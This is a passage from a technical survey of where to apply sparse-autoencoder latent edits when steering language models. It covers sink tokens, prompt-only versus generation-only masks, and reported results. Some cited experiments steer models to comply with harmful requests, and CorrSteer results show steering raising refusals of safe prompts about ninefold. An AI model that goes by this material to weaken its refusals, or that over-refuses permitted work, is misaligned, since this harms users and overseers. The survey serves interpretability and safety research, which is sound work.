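Many public dictionaries were not trained on sink tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when training Gemma Scope, and excluded special tokens when evaluating it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, largely kept the same training method and also excluded special tokens from evaluation. Delisle and Tan list Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, as excluding special tokens too. Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, removed activations with extreme norms but did not publish the cut-off.

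There is a good reason to do this. A standard training loss is the squared reconstruction error, so a few enormous vectors can dominate it. The same problem affects the usual quality measure, the fraction of variance unexplained. If the top component accounts for a share w of the variance, then

unexplained overall = w · (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere)

When w is close to 1, a dictionary can score almost perfectly by reconstructing one direction. The Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on all tokens explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the top component unexplained. The overall score also depends on text length, because with shorter texts a larger share of tokens come first in their text. A public Pythia-160M dictionary left 2.4% of the variance unexplained with 128-token texts and 11.9% with texts of about 2,000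 tokens joined together, while the unexplained share of variance outside the top component stayed between 18% and 19%.

Excluding sink tokens avoids this but makes the dictionary unreliable on those tokens. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, first on all tokens and then without activations whose norm was more than five times the median. The filter removed about 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token text. These are the results for the sparser dictionaries they tested.

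| Layer | Unexplained, all tokens | Unexplained, extreme norms removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102% | 24% |
| 18 | 23% | 33% |
| 30 | 7% | 28% |

A figure above 100% means the dictionary does worse than always guessing the average activation. At layer 7, fewer than 1% of tokens cause most of that failure. At layers 18 and 30, removing the extreme tokens raises the figure because it removes variance along the top component, which the dictionary reconstructs fairly well. Outside the top component at layer 18, the error is about 20 times the variance, which the score on all tokens doesn't show.

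Delisle and Tan also trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in whether activations with extreme norms were filtered out of the training data. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, the filtered dictionary left 9.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.4% for the standard one. On all tokens, it left 353% unexplained, compared with 0.4% for the standard one. Running GPT-2 on the reconstructions gave a loss of 5.32 with the filtered dictionary and 4.11 with the standard one. The pattern was the same in Gemma-2-2B. Anyone who drops the error term therefore needs to leave sink tokens out of the reconstruction as well as the edit.

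The encoder also produces unreliable latent values at these tokens. In the Hugging Face forum post *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi counted the latents with an activation above 1 at each token of a text. Of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 latents, 5,245 passed this threshold at the first token, compared with 56 to 155 at each later token. A reply from Google attributed the high counts to the user applying a base-model dictionary to the chat model, whose activations have larger norms. This can explain counts somewhat above the expected 68, but not why the first token's count was more than 30 times that of any later token. The text probably began with BOS, which was excluded from the dictionary's training.

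Automatic labels can wrongly present activations on BOS as a latent's meaning. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, labels one Gemma Scope latent as firing on "instances of the token '<bos>'" and has a similar label for a latent from a different Gemma model. The dictionaries were not trained on BOS, so these latents cannot have learned to represent it. BOS activations could also distort steering strengths that researchers set as multiples of a latent's highest recorded activation. If the record includes BOS, the highest value may come from that token and not reflect the latent's ordinary range.

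### Two toy examples

The numbers in this table are invented. The activation at an ordinary token has norm 100, and the activation at a sink token has norm 10,000. The latent's decoder direction d has length 1 and is orthogonal to both activations. The latent's value is 0 at the ordinary token, but the encoder wrongly gives it a value of 3,000 at the sink token.

| | Ordinary token | Sink token |
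|---|---|---|
| Norm of activation | 100 | 10,000 |
| Encoder's value z | 0 | 3,000 |
| Toy example 1: add 50 | +50 | +50 |
| Change in direction | 26.6° | 0.3° |
| Toy example 2: clamp to 50 | +50 | −2,950 |
| Change in direction | 26.6° | 16.4° |

The next block normalises the activation, so the change in direction matters more than the change in length. In toy example 1, the addition has a strong effect at the ordinary token and almost none at the sink. After normalisation, the component along d is 50/√(100² + 50²) = 0.447 of the vector's length at the ordinary token, but only 0.005 at the sink.

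Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink and 20% to ordinary tokens. The ordinary tokens contribute 0.2 × 0.447 = 0.089 units of steering to its output, and the sink contributes 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. Excluding the sink would reduce the steering that this head passes on by only about 4%, so including or excluding BOS should make little difference for additive steering after the sink has formed. By the same calculation, heads with strong sinks pass on much less steering than their total attention would suggest.

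Because of normalisation, the full mask, which steers at every position, also no longer shifts all keys equally. It barely changes the sink's key but shifts the keys of ordinary tokens. It can therefore move attention between the sink and the rest of the text, even if nothing else changes.

In toy example 2, the clamp subtracts the false value, so the sink's displacement is −2,950 and its normalised vector has a component of −0.283 along d. The sink contributes 0.8 × (−0.283) = −0.226 through the same head, which outweighs the +0.089 from ordinary tokens. A clamp meant to promote a concept would therefore push this head's output in the opposite direction. Ablation is no safer, since it subtracts the whole false value of 3,000.

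Whether this happens depends on the encoder's value at the sink and the kind of clamp. If the value is zero, the clamp does no more harm than the addition. Minimum clamping, which never lowers a latent, leaves the sink unchanged whenever the false value is above c. BOS has the same activation at a given layer in every text, so a researcher can measure the displacement before steering by running the encoder on BOS once.

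The sink is less protected from edits that scale with a token's norm than from a fixed addition. One family of steering methods rotates activations without using dictionaries and keeps their norms fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that first tokens in Llama and Qwen have their own distribution of norms, and concludes that such methods should preserve each token's norm instead of giving all tokens the same one. Even then, a rotation by a fixed angle turns the sink as far as any other token. In the toy setting, rotating the sink by 26.6° would displace it by about 4,600. Setting the steering strength as a share of each token's norm would cause a similar problem.

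### Edits made before the sink forms

The toy examples assume that the massive activation already exists. In the layers before it forms, the first token's activation has an ordinary norm, so the same addition rotates it much more. This can weaken the massive activation, which depends on the squared alignment with u. If the first token points exactly along u with a norm of 100, adding a vector of norm 50 at right angles leaves 80% of the amplification, and adding one of norm 300 leaves 10%. A moderate edit would probably do little harm, because the massive values would still dominate the vector after normalisation, but a strong one could stop the sink from forming.

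Delisle and Tan's results show how much that could raise the loss. They removed the top component from the output of one early MLP block at a time, which is again not a latent edit. The loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 when they removed it from the second layer's MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.58 to 10.11 when they removed it from the fourth layer's MLP in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing a random direction had no effect. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen's massive activations form in two layers, one of which is the fourth.

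Both losses are far higher than those after deletion in a middle layer. Restoring the original component in the middle layer did not help much (the losses were still 10.82 and 10.38), so the damage must have happened in the layers between. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, by contrast, removing the component from any one of the tested early MLP blocks changed the loss by less than 0.02 nats.

An early edit could also create new sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studies a speech recogniser built on Llama and reports that later sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as BOS. Rotating an ordinary token towards BOS turned it into a sink with massive activations, and rotating two sink tokens away from BOS removed both effects. A latent whose decoder direction lies partly along the BOS direction might also turn ordinary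 tokens into sinks if added strongly enough in an early layer, although no one has shown this for a dictionary latent.

### Three ways to exclude sinks

An exclusion mask sets m_t to 0 at sink tokens and otherwise follows the chosen position rule. Researchers can define the mask by a token's place in the input array, whether it is a special token, or the norm of its activation. The table shows whether each definition catches the massive activations in Delisle and Tan's tests. The last column uses a cut-off of ten times the median norm.

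| Model and input | First entry | Special tokens | Norm above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B with BOS | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B without BOS | Partly | No | Not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B with BOS, left padding | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Skipping the first entry is the easiest method to program, but also the easiest to get wrong. It fails with left padding, as the Gemma results show, and programs that generate replies to several prompts at once commonly pad on the left. It can also fail during decoding. With stored keys and values, each decoding pass contains just one new token, which is the first entry of its array. Code that skips the first entry in every pass would leave the entire reply unedited, so an edit intended for every position except BOS would apply only to the prompt. A safe version counts positions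 from the first token that isn't padding and keeps counting through decoding.

Skipping special tokens works with left padding but misses sinks on ordinary words, such as the first word in GPT-2. It can also weaken steering unnecessarily in chat models, which use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The last token of a chat prompt is often part of such a marker, and the first word of the reply depends directly on that position. Excluding only BOS allows steering at that position.

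A norm cut-off finds massive activations wherever they occur, which makes it the best of the three for Qwen and Pythia. The right cut-off depends on the layer. On Qwen3-8B at layers 7 and 18, cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm all removed the same 0.8% of tokens. At layer 30, cut-offs of 5 and 10 still removed 0.8%, but a cut-off of 20 removed none. No cut-off works at layers before the massive activations form, or in models that have sinks but no massive activations. The code has to measure the norm before it applies the edit, because a strong edit can increase the norm of an ordinary activation.

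For an edit in an early layer, researchers could run the prompt without the edit, find the positions with extreme norms in a middle layer, and use those positions as the mask. This mask cannot cover generated tokens, because they do not exist yet when the prompt is run.

Delisle and Tan instead change the dictionary. They remove the top component from the activations, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the component back after reconstruction. The encoder no longer receives the signal that dominates sink tokens, which should make large false values less likely. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the extra loss from running the model on reconstructions by 44%. It does not fully protect the sink, though, because the decoder directions need not be orthogonal to the top component.

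### Steering results that include BOS

Jørgensen and Hansen steer Gemma 2 9B successfully while clamping latents at every token, including BOS, so including BOS need not ruin steering on that model. This may not hold for other models, because Gemma 2 9B is one of the least sensitive to this kind of damage. Even deleting its top component raised the loss by only 0.33 nats, compared with 5.87 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Jørgensen and Hansen also tune the strength for each latent, which can partly adjust for the displacement at BOS, since that displacement is the same for every prompt.

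Damage at BOS is one possible reason for Jørgensen and Hansen's weaker results on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, since Delisle and Tan found that the base version of that model depends heavily on its massive activation. But the dictionaries also differ, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not repeat the experiment with BOS excluded, which would be a simple way to test this explanation on Llama.

Delisle and Tan also edit latents at every token except padding, in a test that tries to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". They take two versions of a sentence, one with a singular and one with a plural subject, and at each token they add

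Σ_j [z_j(other sentence) − z_j(this sentence)] d_j

summed over the chosen latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this switched the verb in about 65% of cases. But BOS has the same activation in both sentences, so the difference there is exactly zero, however unreliable the encoder's values are. The mask includes BOS, but the edit has no effect on it.

None of these experiments compares steering the same latent with and without BOS, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The mechanism suggests that including BOS would matter most for clamping and ablation in Llama or Qwen, using a dictionary trained without sink tokens. It would probably matter least for a fixed addition in a middle layer.

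## Editing only the prompt or only the generated tokens

The simplest way to edit fewer positions is to turn the edit off during either the prompt pass or decoding. A prompt-only edit has to influence the reply after the edit has stopped. A generation-only edit doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, but it acts on every token the model writes. The choice depends largely on how long an edit's effect lasts.

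### Four rules and the boundary between them

Let n be the position of the last prompt token, so the reply begins at position n + 1. The table gives the mask for each rule when the prompt is "Recommend a bridge to visit" (n = 6) and the reply is "The Golden Gate Bridge". The last column lists the reply tokens that the model predicts from an edited position.

| Rule | Mask is 1 where | Positions | Tokens predicted from an edited position |
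|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | t ≤ n | 1–6 | The |
| Last prompt token | t = n | 6 | The |
| Short span of k = 3 | n ≤ t < n + k | 6–8 | The, Golden, Gate |
| Generated tokens, strict | t > n | 7–10 | Golden, Gate, Bridge |
| Generated tokens, from n | t ≥ n | 6–10 | The, Golden, Gate, Bridge |

"Generated tokens only" can mean starting at position n or at n + 1, because position n belongs to the prompt but produces the first token of the reply. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) starts at n. This is the better choice for steering the whole reply, since the first token often matters a great deal. A refusal may begin with "Sorry", and a multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, in which case starting at n + 1 has no effect.

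The strict version is easy to produce by accident. Code that edits activations only during decoding misses position n, the last prompt position, because the model processes it in the prompt pass. To include it, the code must also edit that position during the prompt pass.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, call the short-span rule Prefix Steering. With k = 1, it edits only the last prompt token. Their "full steering" runs from n to the end of the reply, so unlike the every-position rule, it does not edit the earlier prompt tokens.

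### What a prompt edit leaves behind

After a prompt edit stops, it can still affect the reply through the stored keys and values and the words it has caused the model to write.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested whether refusal steering works mainly by changing attention weights or the values that attention passes on. Their main steering direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it is not a dictionary latent. They added it to make the model refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make the model comply with harmful ones. They applied the edit at both prompt and generated tokens in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

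At each step of the reply, the model first ran on the same text without steering, and its attention weights were saved. It then ran with steering, but with the saved weights in place of its own. This weakened the steering by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the values instead weakened it by 64%. The steering direction therefore worked mostly by changing the information that attention passed on, and much less by changing which tokens received attention.

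This fits the earlier formula, in which a head passes on a multiple of W_V d. Cheng and colleagues note that their version of this calculation also applies to latents. The percentages may not generalise, since they come from one behaviour and one kind of direction.

They may not apply to prompt-only edits either. Unlike an edit at every position, a prompt-only edit directly shifts only some keys, so changes in the attention weights could matter more.

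A prompt-only edit also doesn't pass the steering direction directly to the MLP blocks at reply tokens, which receive only what attention brings from the prompt. The direct route mattered in this experiment, since steering weakened by 45% on average when Cheng and colleagues removed the direction from the inputs to the MLP blocks.

The share of attention on the edited tokens can also shrink as the reply grows. The table shows this share in the bridge example, assuming for simplicity that a head divides its attention evenly among all tokens so far.

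| Rule | 4 reply tokens | 94 reply tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 60% | 6% |
| Last prompt token | 10% | 1% |
| Generated tokens, from n | 50% | 95% |

Real attention heads spread their attention unevenly, and some keep attending to the prompt however long the reply becomes. A prompt-only edit that still works after hundreds of tokens must depend on these heads, the text already generated, or both.

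### Continued editing and text already written

Once a reply has started on a subject, the existing text makes the model more likely to stay on it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly this works against an edit applied throughout the reply. They steered with latents unrelated to the question, such as one for culinary terms while the model explained how to organise a closet.

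The replies usually drifted off the subject. But in 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B wrote something like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 of these recoveries and compared three continuations, all with the steering left on. A judge model scored how relevant each continuation was to the question.

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
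|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic text was as long as the text that followed the model's correction. It raised the score by about 22 points under the same steering, so text already written can offset part of the effect of a continuing edit. The experiment did not include an unsteered continuation from the same text, so it does not show how much the edit still lowered the score.

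McKenzie and colleagues attribute about half of the recovery to the recent on-topic text and leave the other half unexplained. Some of the rest may come from how they chose the cases. In all 447 replies, the second attempt had scored better than the first, so the selection guaranteed that the model's own corrections were successful but gave the other two conditions no such advantage.

Another test removed the steering partway through a reply. The unsteered model continued from the off-topic openings of steered replies, which were 500 to 2,000 characters long. It explicitly started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections improved the answer. With steering left on for the same questions, the model started over in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the corrections helped. The steered replies did not continue from the same openings, so the two conditions differ in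 text as well as steering.

At least 86% of the unsteered continuations had no explicit restart. Some of these may have stayed off topic because of the text alone, but others may have returned to the question without announcing it, which the judge did not count.

McKenzie and colleagues took the directions from a dictionary trained on layer 50 but added them at layer 33. This mismatch weakens any claim about what the latents represent, but it matters less for the comparison of texts. The model recovered at a similar rate (3.6%) when they steered it with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles.

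### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu tested whether editing one or five tokens can replace steering throughout the reply, using Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Their steering directions are differences between average activations on two sets of examples, not dictionary latents.

Three of the five tasks involve a quality of the reply: refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment or politeness. For these, Zhu and Zhu measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The other two ask for the final answer to a mathematics problem in a particular format, either inside a box command or in plain text. For these, they measured ability by whether the answer was correct.

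The experiments used additive steering and COAST, a method that rotates each activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length. The layer and strength were chosen on 50 tuning examples to give the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability. Brief and full steering used the same layer but could use different strengths.

Across models and tasks, editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, with less harm to general ability. On OLMo 3 7B, editing one token generally preserved the most ability, while editing five gave stronger control with some loss of ability. Full steering still gave the strongest control in several settings. In the refusal task on OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit beyond a short span added a little control and further reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy.

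Part of this advantage is to be expected, because a model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it answers an MMLU-Pro question. Full steering pushes all of them towards politeness or refusal, while a one-token edit doesn't act directly on any of the reply tokens.

The formatting results are stronger evidence that an effect can last. In Zhu and Zhu's refusal example, the edit makes the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest follows naturally from that word. In the formatting tasks, the edit ends at or near the start of the reply, but the required format appears only in the reply's last line, after reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens.

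Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect reaches that line. The stored keys and values could carry it, or the edit could change the early reasoning in a way that later leads to the required format. One could test this by keeping the first part of the steered reply, recomputing its keys and values without the edit, and letting the model continue. If the format still appeared, the text alone would be enough to produce it.

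These results may not apply fully to latents, because Zhu and Zhu computed their directions from activations at the last prompt token, the same position that one-token steering edits. A latent's decoder direction comes from training on many kinds of positions and may have no special effect at that one. A brief latent edit can probably also have a lasting effect, but it is unknown how often editing one token would be enough.

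### Trading positions for strength

An edit at one position can partly make up for its smaller reach by being stronger. Zhu and Zhu's Lemma 5 estimates how much stronger it must be. Suppose that full steering adds λr at a set of positions S, where r is the direction and λ is the strength. For a given attention head and a given later token, let A_i be the share of attention on position i before steering. A single edit at position j then needs a strength of

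β = λ · (sum of A_i over S) / A_j

For example, if the steered tokens together receive 0.40 of the attention and the chosen token receives 0.20, the single edit must be twice as strong (β = λ × 0.40 / 0.20 = 2λ), because a head passes on each edit in proportion to the attention on the edited token. If the chosen token received only 0.02, the edit would have to be 20 times as strong.

The match is exact if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise there is an error, which the lemma bounds by a multiple of

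|q · W_K r| / √d_k

where q is the query at the later token, W_K is the matrix that produces keys and d_k is their length. This quantity measures how much the direction changes the attention score of an edited token. Zhu and Zhu checked the prediction on OLMo 3 7B by comparing a weak edit at 128 positions (λ = 0.1) with single edits of different strengths. The predicted strength gave the closest match in attention output.

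However, no single strength can match full steering everywhere, because the ratio differs between heads and changes as the reply grows. When the model predicts the first reply token, full steering has edited only position n, so the correct ratio is 1. Doubling the strength to compensate for later positions therefore oversteers the first token.

Normalisation also limits steering, which the lemma does not account for. If the edit is at right angles to the activation and s times as long, the steering component after normalisation is s/√(1 + s²) of the vector's length, which cannot exceed 1. With s = 0.1 at every steered token, the head receives 0.40 × 0.0995 = 0.040 units of steering. A single token with 0.20 of the attention needs s = 0.203 to supply the same amount, close to the predicted doubling.

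With s = 1, the steered tokens supply 0.40 × 0.707 = 0.283 units. Doubling the edit strength on the single token supplies 0.179 units, or 63% of that amount, and no edit strength can raise its contribution above 0.20. Replacing edits on several tokens with a stronger edit on one therefore works well for weak edits but fails for strong ones.

Even an exact match in attention output would not make β the best strength. Full steering also changes each reply token directly, and matching its influence could reproduce its harm to general ability. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths from measured behaviour rather than from the formula.

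### Selecting latents from the reply

CorrSteer gives some direct evidence about dictionary latents. Cho and colleagues run a model on training examples and record whether each reply is correct or has the desired behaviour. For each latent, they compute how strongly its highest activation over the generated tokens correlates with success, and they keep only latents with a positive correlation.

They set each selected latent's strength to its average activation over the successful examples. During testing, they add the latent's decoder direction, scaled by this strength, from position n onwards. One version uses a single latent, another uses one latent per layer, and a third starts with one per layer and drops those that do not help on validation examples.

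On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBQ, the reply is a single token, so editing from position n edits only the last prompt token. These three benchmarks therefore test the last-prompt-token rule, even though Cho and colleagues describe the method as steering during generation. The table gives scores for Gemma 2 2B in per cent. BBQ tests for social bias, HarmBench measures refusal of harmful requests, and XSTest also checks whether the model refuses safe ones.

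| Test | Positions edited | Unsteered | One latent per layer | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Last prompt token | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Last prompt token | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Last prompt token | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Last prompt token | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| HarmBench | From n to the end | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| XSTest | From n to the end | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
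| SimpleQA | From n to the end | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | From n to the end | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Steering at the last prompt token produced small or moderate gains on all four single-token tests. Results varied much more on tests with longer replies, where refusal of harmful requests on HarmBench rose sharply but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell. With one latent per layer, both results were unstable across random seeds, with standard deviations of 8.8 points on HarmBench and 24.4 on GSM8K.

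The GSM8K test also shows that the suitable strength depends on the number of edited positions. A latent's highest activation in a long solution may occur at only one token. Strengths based on these peaks were too large to add at every token, so Cho and colleagues used average activations for this test.

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues multiplied all the strengths by the same factor. Over-refusal here is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

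| Factor | HarmBench refusal | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2.0 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the normal strength, the model refused about nine times as many safe prompts as it did without steering, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that over-refusal stays low. At twice the normal strength, refusal collapsed but MMLU fell by only 2.3 points. One likely reason is that the edit acts at a single position on MMLU but on every token of the reply on HarmBench, where its errors can build up. The tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

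Cho and colleagues compare different positions for selecting latents, but not for editing them. In an earlier experiment, selecting latents by their activations over all tokens gave 52.9% on MMLU and 47.1% on HarmBench, while selecting them by their highest activation in the reply gave 56.3% and 67.5%. The all-token version must include the prompt, because otherwise the two methods would be identical on a one-token reply. This is good evidence for reading latents from generated tokens, but it does not show where to edit them.

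### Stopping early or fading out

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) edit latents only on the first 100 generated tokens. They find latents linked to harmful or harmless replies in eight languages, then ablate or amplify them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying latents linked to harmless replies reduced the rate of harmful replies in German by 12.1 percentage points, and 92% of the replies remained fully fluent.

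An edit limited to the start of a reply can still have large side effects. One test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ablated latents linked to harmless replies in Vietnamese and swapped in latents linked to harmful replies in Chinese. Harmful replies fell by 4 points, but the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 points, and only 64% of the replies were fully fluent. The same procedure hardly affected the language of Llama's replies.

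The experiments test only a 100-token span, so they do not show that 100 tokens is a good length. The language measure covers whole replies, so it does not separate lines written during the edit from those written afterwards. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also replace each edited activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which drops the error term and could cause some of the lost fluency.

They select latents by their activations at the last prompt token but start editing at the first generated token. Taken literally, this rule is the strict version, so it cannot change the first token of the reply. Starting one position earlier would be a simple way to test how much that token matters.

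Instead of stopping an intervention at a fixed point, researchers can gradually reduce its strength. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models with one latent on mathematics problems without worked examples, reducing the latent's strength during the reply. Xie also tested the unsteered models with a single word added to the prompt. The scores are the percentages of replies in which the last number was the correct answer.

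| Model and method | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, unsteered | 5.8 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| 2B, "Since" added | 16.4 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 42.7 |
| 2B, one latent | 16.8 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| 9B, unsteered | 22.3 | 72.7 | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| 9B, "to" added | 48.7 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 67.5 |
| 9B, one latent | 49.1 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 68.6 |

Steering with the latent and adding the word gave almost the same scores on every test. The latent may help only by making the model start with a useful word, which then influences the rest of the solution. Constant steering at high strength made the 2B model repeat "Since" over and over, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, editing only the last prompt token should give most of the benefit.

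Zhu and Zhu show how editing an existing token could imitate adding one. Suppose an attention head gives the last prompt token a weight of 3 and the added word a weight of 1, before the weights are scaled to sum to one. An edit would have the same effect on that head if it raised the prompt token's weight to 4 and changed its value to three quarters of its original value plus one quarter of the added word's. Such an edit exists under mild conditions, but it depends on the prompt and on the attending token, so a latent's fixed direction can only approximate it.

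Xie's formula for the strength at step t of the reply is

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here α is the initial strength, ω controls how soon the strength falls, and k controls how steeply. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strengths at the first five steps are 400, 79, 25, 10 and 5. The first step receives about 76% of the total steering strength, so the rule is close to a one-token edit.

Fast decay (k = 3 or 4) worked better than slow decay (k = 1 or 2), and constant steering did poorly. But slower decay also applies more steering in total, about 3,360 units over 100 steps for k = 1 compared with about 530 for k = 4. Xie kept the starting strength at 400 in this comparison, so slow decay may have done worse because of the larger total rather than the longer duration. The formula has no token index, so it is unclear whether each step edits only the newest token or all the text so far.

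Zhu and Zhu also tested decaying steering strengths on OLMo 3 7B, including an exponential rule that falls to 37% of its initial strength after 128 tokens. These rules gave more control than brief steering in several settings, but did not consistently improve both control and ability. Their exponential rule decays much more slowly than Xie's best ones, so the two results are compatible.

Constant steering worked well in some of Xie's other tests. One latent made Gemma 2 9B write entirely in lower case in 92% of replies, and another produced upper case in 82%. Without steering or an instruction, the model did neither. A model has to maintain letter case at every token, so a lasting edit makes more sense here than in a mathematics problem. But Xie did not test a decaying edit on these tasks.

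### Matching the rule to the task

Editing the last prompt token, or a short span starting there, should work best when the first few words of the response determine the rest, as in refusing a request, choosing an answer letter or beginning a step-by-step solution. A brief edit also avoids interfering directly with later reasoning, which matters because clamping a refusal latent throughout can substantially reduce general ability.

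Editing all prompt tokens makes more sense when the aim is to change how the model uses something in the prompt. In the bridge example, the latent is active at "bridge" but inactive at the last prompt token, so ablating it only at the last token does nothing. Ablating it only in the reply leaves the bridge information in the prompt's stored keys and values, where the model can still retrieve it. Ablating it at every prompt token removes its contribution before later layers store it.

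Prompt-only edits are also convenient because the system makes the edit once and then generates the reply normally. If many requests share the same opening text, it can reuse the edited keys and values. But the edit may interfere with how the model processes the request, and its influence may fade in a long reply.

Editing generated tokens should work better than editing only the prompt when every part of the reply needs the property, as with letter case, or when the existing text works against the edit. McKenzie and colleagues' results illustrate the second case, since on-topic text offset part of the steering even though the edit never stopped. A brief edit would have counteracted that text less. Errors from editing generated tokens can accumulate over a long reply, although a gate that edits only some of those tokens could reduce them.

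These recommendations are mostly inferences from how the edits work, because few studies tune the strength separately for each position rule. At equal strength, a last-token edit may be too weak, and a full-reply edit may look harmful even though a lower strength would have achieved the same control with less damage.

Zhu and Zhu retune the strength for each duration, but for additive steering they try only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. If the best strength were 1 for a one-token edit and 0.3 for full steering, only the one-token edit could use its best strength. Full steering would have to use 0.1, which might be too weak, or 1, which might do unnecessary harm. Trying several strengths between 0.1 and 1, and comparing general ability at equal levels of control, would show how much of the brief edit's advantage comes from position.

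## Editing only where the latent fires

The firing rule avoids activating a latent at tokens where it is normally inactive, so it makes no edits to a text unrelated to the latent's subject. It therefore can't introduce a new subject, and researchers use it mostly for suppression.

### The equivalence for ablation

For ablation with the error term kept, the firing rule and the full mask are the same edit, because −m_t z_t d is zero wherever the latent is inactive. With the same random seed, the two runs produce the same reply.

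Other edits differ. The table gives the multiple of d that each edit adds on the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge opened", again using invented activations.

| Token | z_t | Ablation, either rule | Clamp to 10, all tokens | Clamp to 10, firing only | Clamp to −20, all tokens | Clamp to −20, firing only | Add 10, all tokens | Add 10, firing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | −20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
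| Golden | 2 | −2 | +8 | +8 | −22 | −22 | +10 | +10 |
| Gate | 5 | −5 | +5 | +5 | −25 | −25 | +10 | +10 |
| Bridge | 8 | −8 | +2 | +2 | −28 | −28 | +10 | +10 |
| opened | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | −20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |

In a five-token phrase about the bridge, editing every token and editing only where the latent fires give different results at "The" and "opened", where the latent is inactive. The results differ by the full clamp value when clamping, or by the full added amount when adding. In ordinary text the latent is inactive at nearly every token, so the two rules differ at nearly every token. Multiplying a latent's value by a constant needs no mask because zero stays zero, but mean-ablation needs one if its reference value isn't zero.

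The equivalence holds only if researchers keep the error term and use the dictionary's own cut-off to decide where the latent fires. If they drop the error term, a program that runs only the firing tokens through the dictionary loses the error only at those tokens, while the full mask loses it everywhere. If they count only activations above 3 as firing, ablation leaves the activation of 2 at "Golden" in place.

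### DSPA edits only active latents

In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) steer models towards replies that people prefer, without retraining. They use one dictionary in an early or middle layer to read the prompt and another in a later layer to make the edits. To prepare, they take about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each later latent, they compare the share of tokens at which it fires in the two responses. To link an early latent to the later ones, they add up these differences over the prompts where the early latent fires unusually often.

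For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 early latents that fire on the largest share of its tokens and uses their links to pick the 16 later latents most associated with rejected responses. During decoding, it lowers whichever of the 16 are active at the current token:

z_j → max(z_j − 0.2 M_t, 0)

M_t is the largest latent activation at that token. The table gives the scores other language models assigned on two sets of open-ended tasks. The "fixed set" columns are for a baseline that edits the same latents for every prompt.

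| Model | MT-Bench, unedited | MT-Bench, DSPA | MT-Bench, fixed set | AlpacaEval, unedited | AlpacaEval, DSPA | AlpacaEval, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.39 | 3.49 | 17.5 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.33 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
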